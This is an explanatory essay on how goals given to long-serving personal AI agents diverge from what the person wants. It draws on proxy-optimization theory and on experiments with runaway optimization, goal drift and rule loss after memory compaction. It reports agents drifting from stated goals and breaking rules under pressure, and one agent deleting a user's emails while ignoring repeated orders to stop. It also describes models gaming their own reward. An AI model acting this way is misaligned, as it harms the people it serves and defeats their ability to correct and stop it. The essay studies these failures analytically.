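# Specifying Goals for AI Agents That Act for a Person over Decades, and Why Simulated Trajectories Drift from the Intended Values

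## What it means to give an agent a goal for decades

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act for one person and keeps a memory of that person between sessions. Today such agents mostly run errands. In the future, one might manage a person's health, money and affairs for thirty years or more, based on a goal the person stated once, at the start. There are good reasons to expect the results to drift from what the person wants, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake.

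*LifeKeeper Diaries* is a piece of interactive fiction about this situation, which Tristan Tran and teammates built at a hackathon around November 2024. Its sixteen AI characters all have the same single instruction, to keep one particular human alive. The player follows the story from the AI's side, skipping ahead by 1, 10 or 100 years at a time to see what the AI did in the meantime to carry out the instruction.

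Its makers describe three patterns in the stories. Some characters take "alive" to mean "exposed to as little risk as possible" and restrict the human more and more. Some conflict with the values of the human, who would rather make their own decisions than have perfect safety. The characters also work to different time scales. One minds physical safety from moment to moment while another tries to extend the lifespan as far as possible, so the same instruction produces quite different lives. A language model generates the stories from prompts, and the team presents the project as mainly an educational tool and a thought experiment. The stories make the problem easy to picture, but they don't measure how often a real agent would behave this way.

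### The terms

An agent might be instructed to "keep this person alive and well". This instruction is the *stated goal*, and the person is the *principal*, the usual term in law and economics for someone on whose behalf another party acts. A stated goal can also be a list of rules or a reward function, which is a formula that scores the agent on what happens.

No sensor can directly measure whether someone is "well", so in practice the agent uses *proxies*, which are measurable stand-ins for part of what the principal cares about. Examples include resting heart rate, hours of sleep, savings balance and days since the last fall. Any of these can improve while the principal's life gets worse.

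A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that follows once the agent starts acting. Suppose the agent talks the principal out of a skiing holiday. The principal stays at home, the injury count stays at zero, and the agent handles the next invitation the same way. After a few years, the friends who went stop asking. No single step would shock anyone. The *divergence* is the gap that develops between what the agent brings about and what the principal wants, whatever its cause.

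An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it plans, or how far ahead outcomes count toward its score. If an agent is trying to keep someone alive over a one-day horizon, the best way is to keep them off the roads. Over forty years, driving to the gym is plainly worth the risk, and a miserable year of surgery and recovery that the principal would have refused may be worth it too. Horizon is separate from length of service, since an agent could look after someone for thirty years while only ever planning a few days ahead.

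### Wiener's warning

The worry is much older than language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere efficiently once they have started them. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine should first make sure that the "purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and not a colourful imitation of it.

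One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory achieves this, but may bankrupt its owner with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because someone in charge of a fast machine may be able to stop it but lack the information to know when they should. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles and motor nerves may still fall over because they get no signals about the position of their limbs.

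Wiener's point about speed fits a personal agent only loosely, because much of what the agent does in a day can wait until the principal has had a chance to object. But Wiener added that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever of them is faster. His example was the individual scientist, who contributes to a process so long that one person can contemplate only a small part of it. The scientist believes that the process serves human ends, and must continually re-examine that belief, though this is only partly possible. A principal twenty years into an arrangement with an agent is in much the same position. Any harm is slow, and no particular day is the obvious one to complain. For a goal that runs for decades, this seems to be the more useful half of the article, though the line about the purpose is the famous one.

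### How a present-day agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a second program, often called a scaffold, that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this set-up in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and a record of events so far. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web browser or a calendar. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out.

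All of that text has to fit in the *context window*, the amount of text the model can consider at once. When the record outgrows the window, the software can replace it with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue, which is called *compaction*. Anything that should last beyond the session has to go into stored memory, typically notes that the scaffold can look up later. The model itself usually stays as its developers released it, so it does not learn from the principal the way a new housekeeper would.

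In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2026) thinks these arrangements are far from adequate. Context windows of millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) are impressive, but they still cannot hold a lifetime of emails, books and calendar entries. Lookup is of limited help because the agent has to know that there is something to look for. The memory features of current chatbots mostly store simple facts, such as which city the user lives in. Spending an hour correcting the model does not change it, so users learn not to bother.

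For such an agent, the goal "keep this person alive and well" is therefore one sentence among a great many. It affects the agent only while it, or some trace of it, is in the context window.

These systems are capable within a single session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, advertises online forms, calendar management, a tax return, a search for a paediatrician, apartment hunting and an appointment at the motor vehicle office. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The advertised tasks are the sort of chores a personal agent would do every day, so it is easy to imagine the same product continuing to work for someone after the session ends.

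### Three sources of divergence

Wiener warned that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. For a chore that lasts an afternoon, that warning covers most of what can go wrong with the goal. Over decades, the agent's goal may also change, and the person may stop wanting what they originally asked for.

Wiener saw one part of the problem, which is that a stated goal can omit things the principal cares about. Suppose an agent with the goal of keeping its principal "alive and well" monitors infection risk and sleep. The principal's sister is getting married abroad during flu season, and the agent politely declines the invitation because the goal doesn't mention family. The principal would have said that the wedding mattered more than a week of bad sleep, had they realized they needed to.

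*Goal drift* is a change in the goal an agent actually pursues while its stated goal stays the same. In Gwern's everyday example, a user clearly tells an agent not to delete their emails and never changes that instruction. Compaction later shortens the agent's record, and the summary omits the instruction. The agent may well delete the emails, since the inbox is untidy and it no longer has a reason not to.

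The last source is *preference change*, a change in what the principal wants. At 45, with small children, a person tells the agent that they want every year of life that medicine can provide. At 78, the same person would prefer a shorter time at home to a longer one in hospital. An agent that keeps trying to prolong their life as much as possible is still following the original instruction. The case is harder when the agent contributed to the change. If it has declined invitations for the principal for two decades, the principal may sincerely prefer quiet evenings, and it is unclear whether the agent has served them well or badly.

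An 80-year-old who never travels may have an agent with a badly specified goal, may have an agent that lost one of its instructions, or may not want to travel. These cases can look identical from outside, but the two failures need largely different repairs. More careful wording won't restore an instruction missing from the record. If the goal was badly specified, perfect recall of what the principal said at 45 makes things worse for the principal at 78.

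Gwern's standard is fairly forgiving. Values can drift, as long as they do so slowly and subtly enough that it doesn't matter much within one human lifetime. That sounds right as a target, but a shift too small to notice in any one year can add up over thirty years.

### How long agents work unaided

The usual measure is METR's "time horizon", which expresses how hard a task an agent can manage in units of human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The name is unfortunate, because this is not a horizon in the sense defined above. METR states that it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, and agents typically finish the tasks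 they succeed at several times faster than people do.

The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has grown quickly. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the figure was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then the task set was running out of hard tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR replaced the set with one that includes much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that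 length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The rate of growth is more certain than the figure itself. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the "working week" could mean anywhere from two days to a little over two weeks.

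Thirty years of full-time work is about 1,500 working weeks. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, growing from one week to 1,500 would take ten or eleven doublings, or a little over three years. This estimate is unreliable, partly because tenfold increases in task length are not all equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

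Test tasks also differ greatly from ordinary work. The tasks in METR's earlier set are self-contained, and a computer can check whether they were done successfully. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. Faisal reports that the real figures are about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after an adjustment) and 9 minutes for Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

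Looking after a person depends largely on judgment, and models are weak at that too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this weakness to training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises against a score, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. It is hard to define a good thirty years for a principal, and it takes decades to confirm one. In METR's new tests, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed good enough to use. The models are improving at judgment too. On the design task, Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

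Even if all of these gaps close, most of the work of keeping someone alive and well will still consist of short, separate errands, such as renewing a prescription, moving an appointment or querying a bill. At three a day, that is about 33,000 errands in thirty years. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could therefore have a time horizon long enough for every errand in its principal's life, but the measurement would not show whether the 20,000th errand serves the same goal as the first.

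## How an incomplete goal does harm when pursued for long

Suppose an agent's 20,000th errand serves the same goal as its first, and the principal wants at 75 exactly what they wanted at 45. If the goal mentions only some of the things the principal cares about, pursuing it can still leave them worse off than on the day they switched the agent on, and the harm can take many years to appear.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when this happens.

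### The model

The model represents the principal's life as L *attributes*, such as health or friendship. More of any attribute is always better. A utility function combines all L attributes into one number, the principal's welfare.

The agent's goal is a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. What the agent does to the other attributes doesn't affect its score.

All the attributes draw on one limited supply of resources, which for a person would be money, attention and the hours in a week. Raising any attribute uses more of the supply, so once the supply runs out, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

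The agent then raises the proxy score bit by bit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about how it does this. Every state along the way must stay within the available resources, and the score must eventually approach its highest possible value, or keep rising if there is no highest value. The principal can change things only through the agent.

If this process settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its floor (Theorem 1). The agent could still raise its score if friendship, which isn't in the proxy, were slightly above its floor. It would lower friendship a little and spend the freed resources on health, which means the process hadn't settled.

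Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad. Whether it is bad depends largely on how low the floors are and how much the principal gained during the decline.

### A worked example

Let welfare be the sum of health, safety, friendship and independence. None of the four can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Each extra point of an attribute therefore uses more of that 100 than the last. Going from 2 to 3 uses 5, and going from 6 to 7 uses 13.

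The agent's instruction is "keep this person alive and well", and its proxy is health plus safety, because sensors can measure those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same arithmetic to a website that recommends content. Its designers include advertising revenue, which is easy to measure, but leave out community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

Suppose health and safety both equal x. Friendship and independence then each equal y = √(50 − x²), and welfare is 2x + 2y. The principal starts at age 45 with x = 2, and has plenty of friends and independence but poor health and some bad habits. The agent raises x by a quarter of a point a year.

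| Years with the agent | Health and safety, each (x) | Friendship and independence, each (y) | Proxy score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 16 | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| about 20¼ | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For twelve years the agent succeeds. The principal gives up a little social life for much better health, and would say that life has improved. Over the next year their welfare falls by only about 0.03 points, which nobody would notice. By year 20 they have lost more than they gained, and their welfare falls by nearly two further points in roughly the last three months, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

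An early check can't catch this, even if it measures welfare perfectly. An agent with all four attributes in its goal would also have raised health and safety from 2 to 5, and could have taken the same path. The two agents first act differently in year 13.

Choosing other attributes for the proxy doesn't help much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair in their version of the example, and each pair eventually left total utility below its starting level. A longer list helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. If the proxy in the personal example also included friendship, so that only independence was missing, the three listed attributes would end at 5.77 each. Welfare would be 17.3, much better than the 14.1 reached with two attributes but still slightly less than the principal had at the start.

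The pace matters too, but the theorems don't cover it because they concern only where the process ends up. A more capable agent reaches the bad half of the table sooner. At a tenth of a point a year instead of a quarter, the agent would need thirty years to reach x = 5, and the principal would live through only the good half of the table.

### When the loss has no limit

In this example the damage stops at 14.1, because friendship and independence can't go below zero. Theorem 2 shows that it can go much further. For any level of welfare, however terrible, the agent will eventually take the principal to that level or below it if a certain condition holds and the floor of even one unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is true of every continuous proxy that leaves something out and rises with each attribute it covers, whatever methods the agent uses.

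The condition, *compactness*, requires that for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states that give the principal at least that level is closed and bounded. Roughly, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad for the principal.

The condition fails, for example, when each point of health gained takes away exactly one point of friendship and the principal values the two equally. The agent can then raise health and lower friendship forever without doing harm, because welfare never changes. The converse of the theorem also holds. Whenever the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy, and some route for improving it, along which welfare keeps coming back up to a fixed level.

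In the worked example, the harm has no limit if friendship and independence can fall below zero. Negative values make sense because being isolated and controlled can be worse than merely lacking friends and freedom. Each point below zero frees one more unit of the supply for health and safety. With friendship and independence both at −10, health and safety reach 7.75 each and welfare is about −4.5. With both at −50, health and safety reach 10 each and welfare is −80. Meanwhile, the proxy score has risen from 14.1 to 20, so the agent records a modest improvement.

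Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a quantity called *sensitivity* to explain which situations are like this. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra welfare from one more point of it, divided by the extra resources that point uses. This is the welfare gained by spending the next unit of resources on that attribute.

At the start of the worked example, moving a unit from friendship to health adds 0.25 points of welfare through health and removes 0.07 through friendship, so the move is well worth making. At x = 5, the gain and the loss are both 0.1. At x = 7, the move adds 0.07 points and removes 0.5, so the agent destroys about seven times as much welfare as it creates. It makes the move anyway because only the health gain counts toward its score.

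Overoptimization tends to occur when sensitivity falls as an attribute grows, either because the principal gets less out of each further point or because each further point costs more. Both seem common in ordinary life. The first hour of exercise in a week does a lot of good and the fifteenth does very little, while the time for it has to come from somewhere. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a principal who keeps revising the proxy can do better, under some further assumptions.)

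### Goodhart's law

This kind of trouble is called *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People usually quote a shorter version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four forms.

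The *regressional* form comes from a proxy that matches the goal imperfectly. An agent tries thirty bedtime routines for a week each and keeps the one that scores best on the sleep tracker. The winner is probably a good routine that also had a lucky week. The principal sleeps better than before, but not as well as the tracker indicated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this as the easiest form to overcome, since an agent that understands statistics can allow for the luck.

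In the *extremal* form, the agent pushes the proxy outside the range where it matched the goal. Among people with high blood pressure, a lower reading usually means better health. But if an agent that has seen only ordinary readings keeps asking the doctor for a stronger prescription, the principal's blood pressure eventually falls so low that they faint on standing up. According to *Embedded Agency*, this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because the proxy stops matching the goal abruptly, and only when optimization gets strong enough. The worked example is mostly extremal, since better health and safety went with a better life for the first twelve years but not afterward.

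*Causal* Goodhart happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Suppose the principal gets up early after sleeping well, and the sleep also makes them cheerful. The agent notices that they are cheerful on days when they get up early, so it sets the alarm for six, which makes them tired instead of cheerful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example from the training of language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that learns to score answers may reward length, which leads to longer answers that are no better.

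In the *adversarial* form, somebody games the proxy. An agent and a million others pick home carers by their online ratings, and over thirty years the care companies learn to improve their ratings instead of their care. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the same term to a model that manipulates its own score. A personal agent could do this too, for example by asking the principal how satisfied they are with life only on Friday evenings. The models in those 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, and the paper includes a warning that its results might not hold for stronger models.

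### How well the model fits a real agent

The agent in Theorem 2 keeps acting for as long as it can raise its score. Present-day agents instead do a task, such as renewing a prescription, then report back and wait. A principal can also write limits or floors into the goal, so that extra safety stops counting at some point. But an agent can move down the table without a long-term plan. If it settles every close decision in favour of health and safety because its instructions name them, a few thousand small decisions can have the same effect as a sustained search for a higher score.

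Real principals can also act for themselves, for example by ringing their friends whatever the agent has put in the calendar. This is probably the most reassuring difference between the model and life, at least in the early years. The protection weakens if the principal hands over more each year and at 80 depends on the agent for money and transport.

In the model, attributes only compete, so more friendship always means fewer resources for health. If seeing friends also keeps people healthy, an agent whose goal covers only health has a reason to protect friendships, and the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works. However, the agent will protect friendships only to the extent that they improve the principal's health. It would protect a weekly walking group, but it might not protect the principal's friendship with an old friend who smokes and keeps them up until two in the morning.

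Diminishing returns are also an assumption. Someone training for the Olympics may want to give up nearly everything else, and a proxy that covers only their training would serve them fairly well, but few people want to live like that for thirty years.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a proxy measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure, meaning how common very large gaps are. A long tail, where huge gaps are unusual but not vanishingly rare, favours the strong form.

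A bathroom scale may be off by a kilo or two but never by fifty, so an agent can't do much damage by exploiting its errors. But a wellbeing score based on steps, sleep and blood tests may be about right for nearly everyone and far too high for a fit person who is desperately lonely. An agent that searches hard for high scores is likely to find lives like that.

### Language models that slid into maximizing one thing

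Everything so far assumes that the goal leaves something out. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models behave similarly when their instructions mention everything that matters. The models received a short description of a simulation. At each step they saw the current numbers and a reward for their last action, then replied with one or two whole numbers, such as how many potatoes to eat.

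There were four tasks:

- Harvest potatoes, which grow back faster the more of them the model leaves.
- Keep one bodily measure near a target while random changes push it up and down. This is *homeostasis*, the way a body holds its temperature steady, and too much is as bad as too little.
- Keep two such measures near their targets at once, with an unlimited supply of food for each.
- Divide up to ten units per step between two stores, where each store pays less per unit the more the model has already put in it.

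Much of what "well" means for a person depends on staying within a right range, as in the homeostasis tasks. An agent that kept raising a person's weight, blood sugar or hours of sleep would do harm. The task with two stores resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in having a fixed budget and diminishing returns, but its goal includes both attributes.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each on every task, for 100 steps per run. Both models mostly managed the task with a single measure. In the potato task, Haiku harvested somewhat too much and GPT-4o mini too little, but neither wiped out the crop.

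Both models did much worse when they had two measures to manage, often after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both measures sensibly until step 42, then began giving one of them too much, and that measure finished 227 above its target of 100. In another run, the amount it chose for one measure grew by five at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25, with a few interruptions, and reached 325 units by step 99. That measure finished almost 11,000 above its target, while the other stayed close to its own.

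The models failed in a similar way with the two stores. In one run, Haiku began with a reasonable split of three units and seven. By step 11 it was putting all ten units into the first store, and it continued until the end, finishing with 1,076 units in one store and 154 in the other. Adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that it was beneficial to balance the two stores improved performance, but failures still occurred. In one run with that sentence, GPT-4o mini still abandoned the first store completely by step 6. The initial good behaviour lasted dozens of steps in some runs and only a handful in others.

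Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often this happened, but they published selected examples and the full logs. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain why they prefer individual runs to averages. Averaging would hide that runs go wrong at different steps and in favour of different objectives, and the successful runs would partly overshadow the failed ones. The last reason is strange, since anybody choosing an agent would want to know how many runs succeed. Some runs did succeed to the end. With ten runs per model on each task, even a complete count would give only a rough rate.

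Models that drifted usually didn't recover. The homeostasis tasks partly explain this, because a model can't consume a negative amount. Once a measure is too high, the model can only choose zero and wait for random changes to bring it down. But the models often didn't choose zero. In the run with the growing portions, GPT-4o mini added another ten units when the measure was already 287 above its target.

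Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, notes that the rewards had turned negative by this stage and the model did not respond to them. This differs from overoptimizing a proxy, where the agent at least gets a high score on the proxy. These models had a goal that covered both objectives and feedback that matched it, but they behaved as though the goal contained only one objective and no upper limit. A principal who specified everything they cared about could therefore still get an agent that pursues only part of it.

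The cause is unknown. Forgetting seems unlikely, since the context window was far from full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions instead of following the instructions, and a run that goes 15, 20, 25 does look like a continued number pattern. They also suggest that training may have taught the models to treat more reward as always better, or to add objectives together so that a gain in one makes up for total neglect of the other. None of this explains why the problem arises only with several objectives, which *BioBlue* leaves as an open question.

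Both models were small even by the standards of early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. In June 2025 Pihlakas proposed one with more models and a "Runaway Index" to record how often and how early they begin runaway behavior, but the proposal included no results.

The closest recent evidence concerns a different kind of failure, the violation of safety rules. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight language models on 828 cases in simulated economic settings. In single situations, the models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases, sometimes without being asked to do anything unsafe. When the agents ran for 30 periods with a memory that carried over, some that complied at first began to break the rules as the pressure to perform increased.

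These tests are all short compared with the decades a personal agent may serve. If each step were one errand and the agent ran three a day, the 100 steps of a *BioBlue* run would last about a month.

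## How an agent's working goal changes over time

The small models in *BioBlue* had complete goals but ended up pursuing only half of them, even though nobody had changed their instructions. An agent that serves one person for years has far more opportunity for this kind of goal drift. On the first day, "keep this person alive and well" may be a large part of what the agent reads before it acts. A month later, it is one line above thousands of lines of appointments, emails and the agent's own replies. All of that text can affect the agent's working goal, which is the goal its behaviour actually serves.

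### A simulated investment fund

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for goal drift. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its instructions give it one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The available shares fall into two groups, one for each goal, so money invested in one group can't be used for the other goal. Each step is one quarter of trading, and the main test lasts thirty quarters.

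Meanwhile the agent receives messages that push it toward the other goal, such as news about rivals doing better and emails from unhappy stakeholders and employees. It also receives technical questions on unrelated subjects, meant to distract it. Once it begins to drift, it reads news articles praising its new strategy as well. None of the messages contains an order to change its goal. The most effective emails appeal to the agent's helpfulness, for example by arguing that more profit would help pension funds.

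Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no such messages. Suppose that in the baseline run the agent puts 80% of its available budget into shares that fit its goal, but under pressure it puts in only 60%. Its drift score is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all long since replaced, so their scores don't describe current models. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models drifted furthest. When the instructions only stated the emissions goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Arike and colleagues nearly eliminated the drift by adding a few sentences telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal", to spend the whole budget on it, and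 to ignore the other goal completely.

The same fix would be awkward for a personal agent. An agent told to care only about its principal's health would resist pressure in emails from the principal's sister, but it is also the agent from the worked example, which ruins its principal's life in twenty years. An agent that sometimes gives way to the sister may serve the principal better. The fund test can count every departure from the goal as a failure because the fund has only one goal.

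In a harder version of the simulation, the agent had to maximize profit until the fund reached a set size, and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. A personal agent might face a similar switch after its principal has a hip operation, when it should keep them at home for three months and then help them get back to normal life. Even with the strong wording, all the models drifted more as the profit phase got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64.

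The agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent its new money almost entirely on the right shares but kept old ones it should have sold. A personal agent that drifted this way would stop adding restrictions once the hip had healed but would leave the existing ones in place.

Arike and colleagues tested two main explanations for drift. The first was that drift came from the distance between the instructions and the current step, in which case any text of the same length should cause it. When they replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. The second was that agents copy their own earlier replies. To test this, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. An agent that copies would produce more random strings and fail to trade. The more random strings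 the record contained, the worse the agents did, and those that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most.

This suggests that the models were partly continuing a pattern. An agent whose record shows it buying oil shares thirty times is likely to buy them again. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected that the same tendency caused the growing portions in *BioBlue*. But most of the correlations in the fund experiment were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

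### When a new model takes over the record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with instructions slightly more explicit than the strong wording. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models did not drift in thirty quarters. Without the further experiments, this result would suggest that better models no longer have the problem of goal drift.

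Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue, for ten more quarters, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for thirty. The instructions at the top still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from it. The "thinking" versions of Gemini and Claude, which write out their reasoning before they act, usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

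When the inherited record included a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified their goal correctly and invested each new budget accordingly, but kept the shares their predecessor had bought, as Haiku had done in the earlier study.

Ambiguous instructions explain some of this. GPT-5-mini did not follow the goal perfectly until the instructions specified that old shares counted as part of the budget. The clearer wording made little difference for most other models. A model's ability to follow its standing instructions over a contradictory user message also did not reliably predict whether it would resist a bad record. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its standing instructions in this way but among the worst at resisting a bad record.

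The effect was much weaker in a second setting, an emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think the effect was weaker mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio with many tools. A personal agent's work is closer to managing a portfolio, because the agent has many tools and its old decisions stay in force until somebody reverses them.

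Over thirty years, a personal agent will change models. Even one replacement a year would mean about thirty handovers. Each time, the new model gets the stated goal plus whatever its predecessor left behind, such as notes, summaries, calendar rules and a long list of past decisions. The new model is usually more capable than the old one, as in the handover experiment.

Real handovers should mostly go better than those in the experiment, which started from a record chosen because it was bad. The experiment measured whether models recover from a bad record, not how often records become bad. Stronger models may also be better at noticing that something is wrong.

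But a new model can't simply distrust the old model's record, because it also contains most of what the agent has learned about the principal. Suppose the old model declined nearly every evening invitation for eight years. The principal may have asked for this after a few exhausting winters, or the old model may have gradually started doing it without being asked. A new model that continues the pattern could be respecting a preference or repeating a mistake. If it starts afresh from "keep this person alive and well", it discards eight years of knowledge, and a principal who did ask for fewer evenings out has to explain why again.

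The record can also keep an agent on the old goal after the principal deliberately changes it. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for fifteen quarters, then rewrote the standing instructions to call for lower emissions, without announcing the change. This time each model was continuing its own record. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of Claude mostly did too. A principal who edits the goal at age 60 should probably tell the agent about the change.

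### What memory passes on

The fund agents could at least still read their instructions. In ordinary use, the instructions may not survive compaction.

Something close to Gwern's example of an agent that forgets not to delete emails has happened. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. According to Yue, whom Willison quotes on a weblog, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the original instruction. It began clearing out old messages. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" within about three minutes, but the agent kept going. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists the case on the basis of Yue's report. Compaction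 explains why the agent started without permission, but not why it ignored three new orders to stop.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often compaction causes this kind of failure. In each test, an agent received a rule, did a long stretch of unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in view, but after a single compaction they broke it 30% of the time. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

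The agents never broke the rule when the summary included it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out (these two figures also cover some tests in which an attacker tried to get the rule removed). As Chen cut the summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The model writing the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. GLM-5.1 was very reliable with its own summaries, but in a smaller experiment it broke the rules 53% of the time when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4.

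The increase in violations also depended heavily on the kind of rule. It was only 6 percentage points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, but 50 points for arbitrary local rules, such as writing emails only in English or not spending more than $100. Nearly everything a principal tells a personal agent is arbitrary in this sense. Nothing in a model's training would indicate that the principal takes no calls before ten, or that their son must not hear about a biopsy yet.

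Compaction did not affect rules in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software keeps intact. Copying a rule back in after each compaction also reduced violations to zero, using about 47 tokens. The instruction "keep this person alive and well" should therefore be easy to preserve indefinitely. But this is only a partial fix, because the principal will make thousands of later remarks over thirty years, and somebody or something has to recognize which ones are rules.

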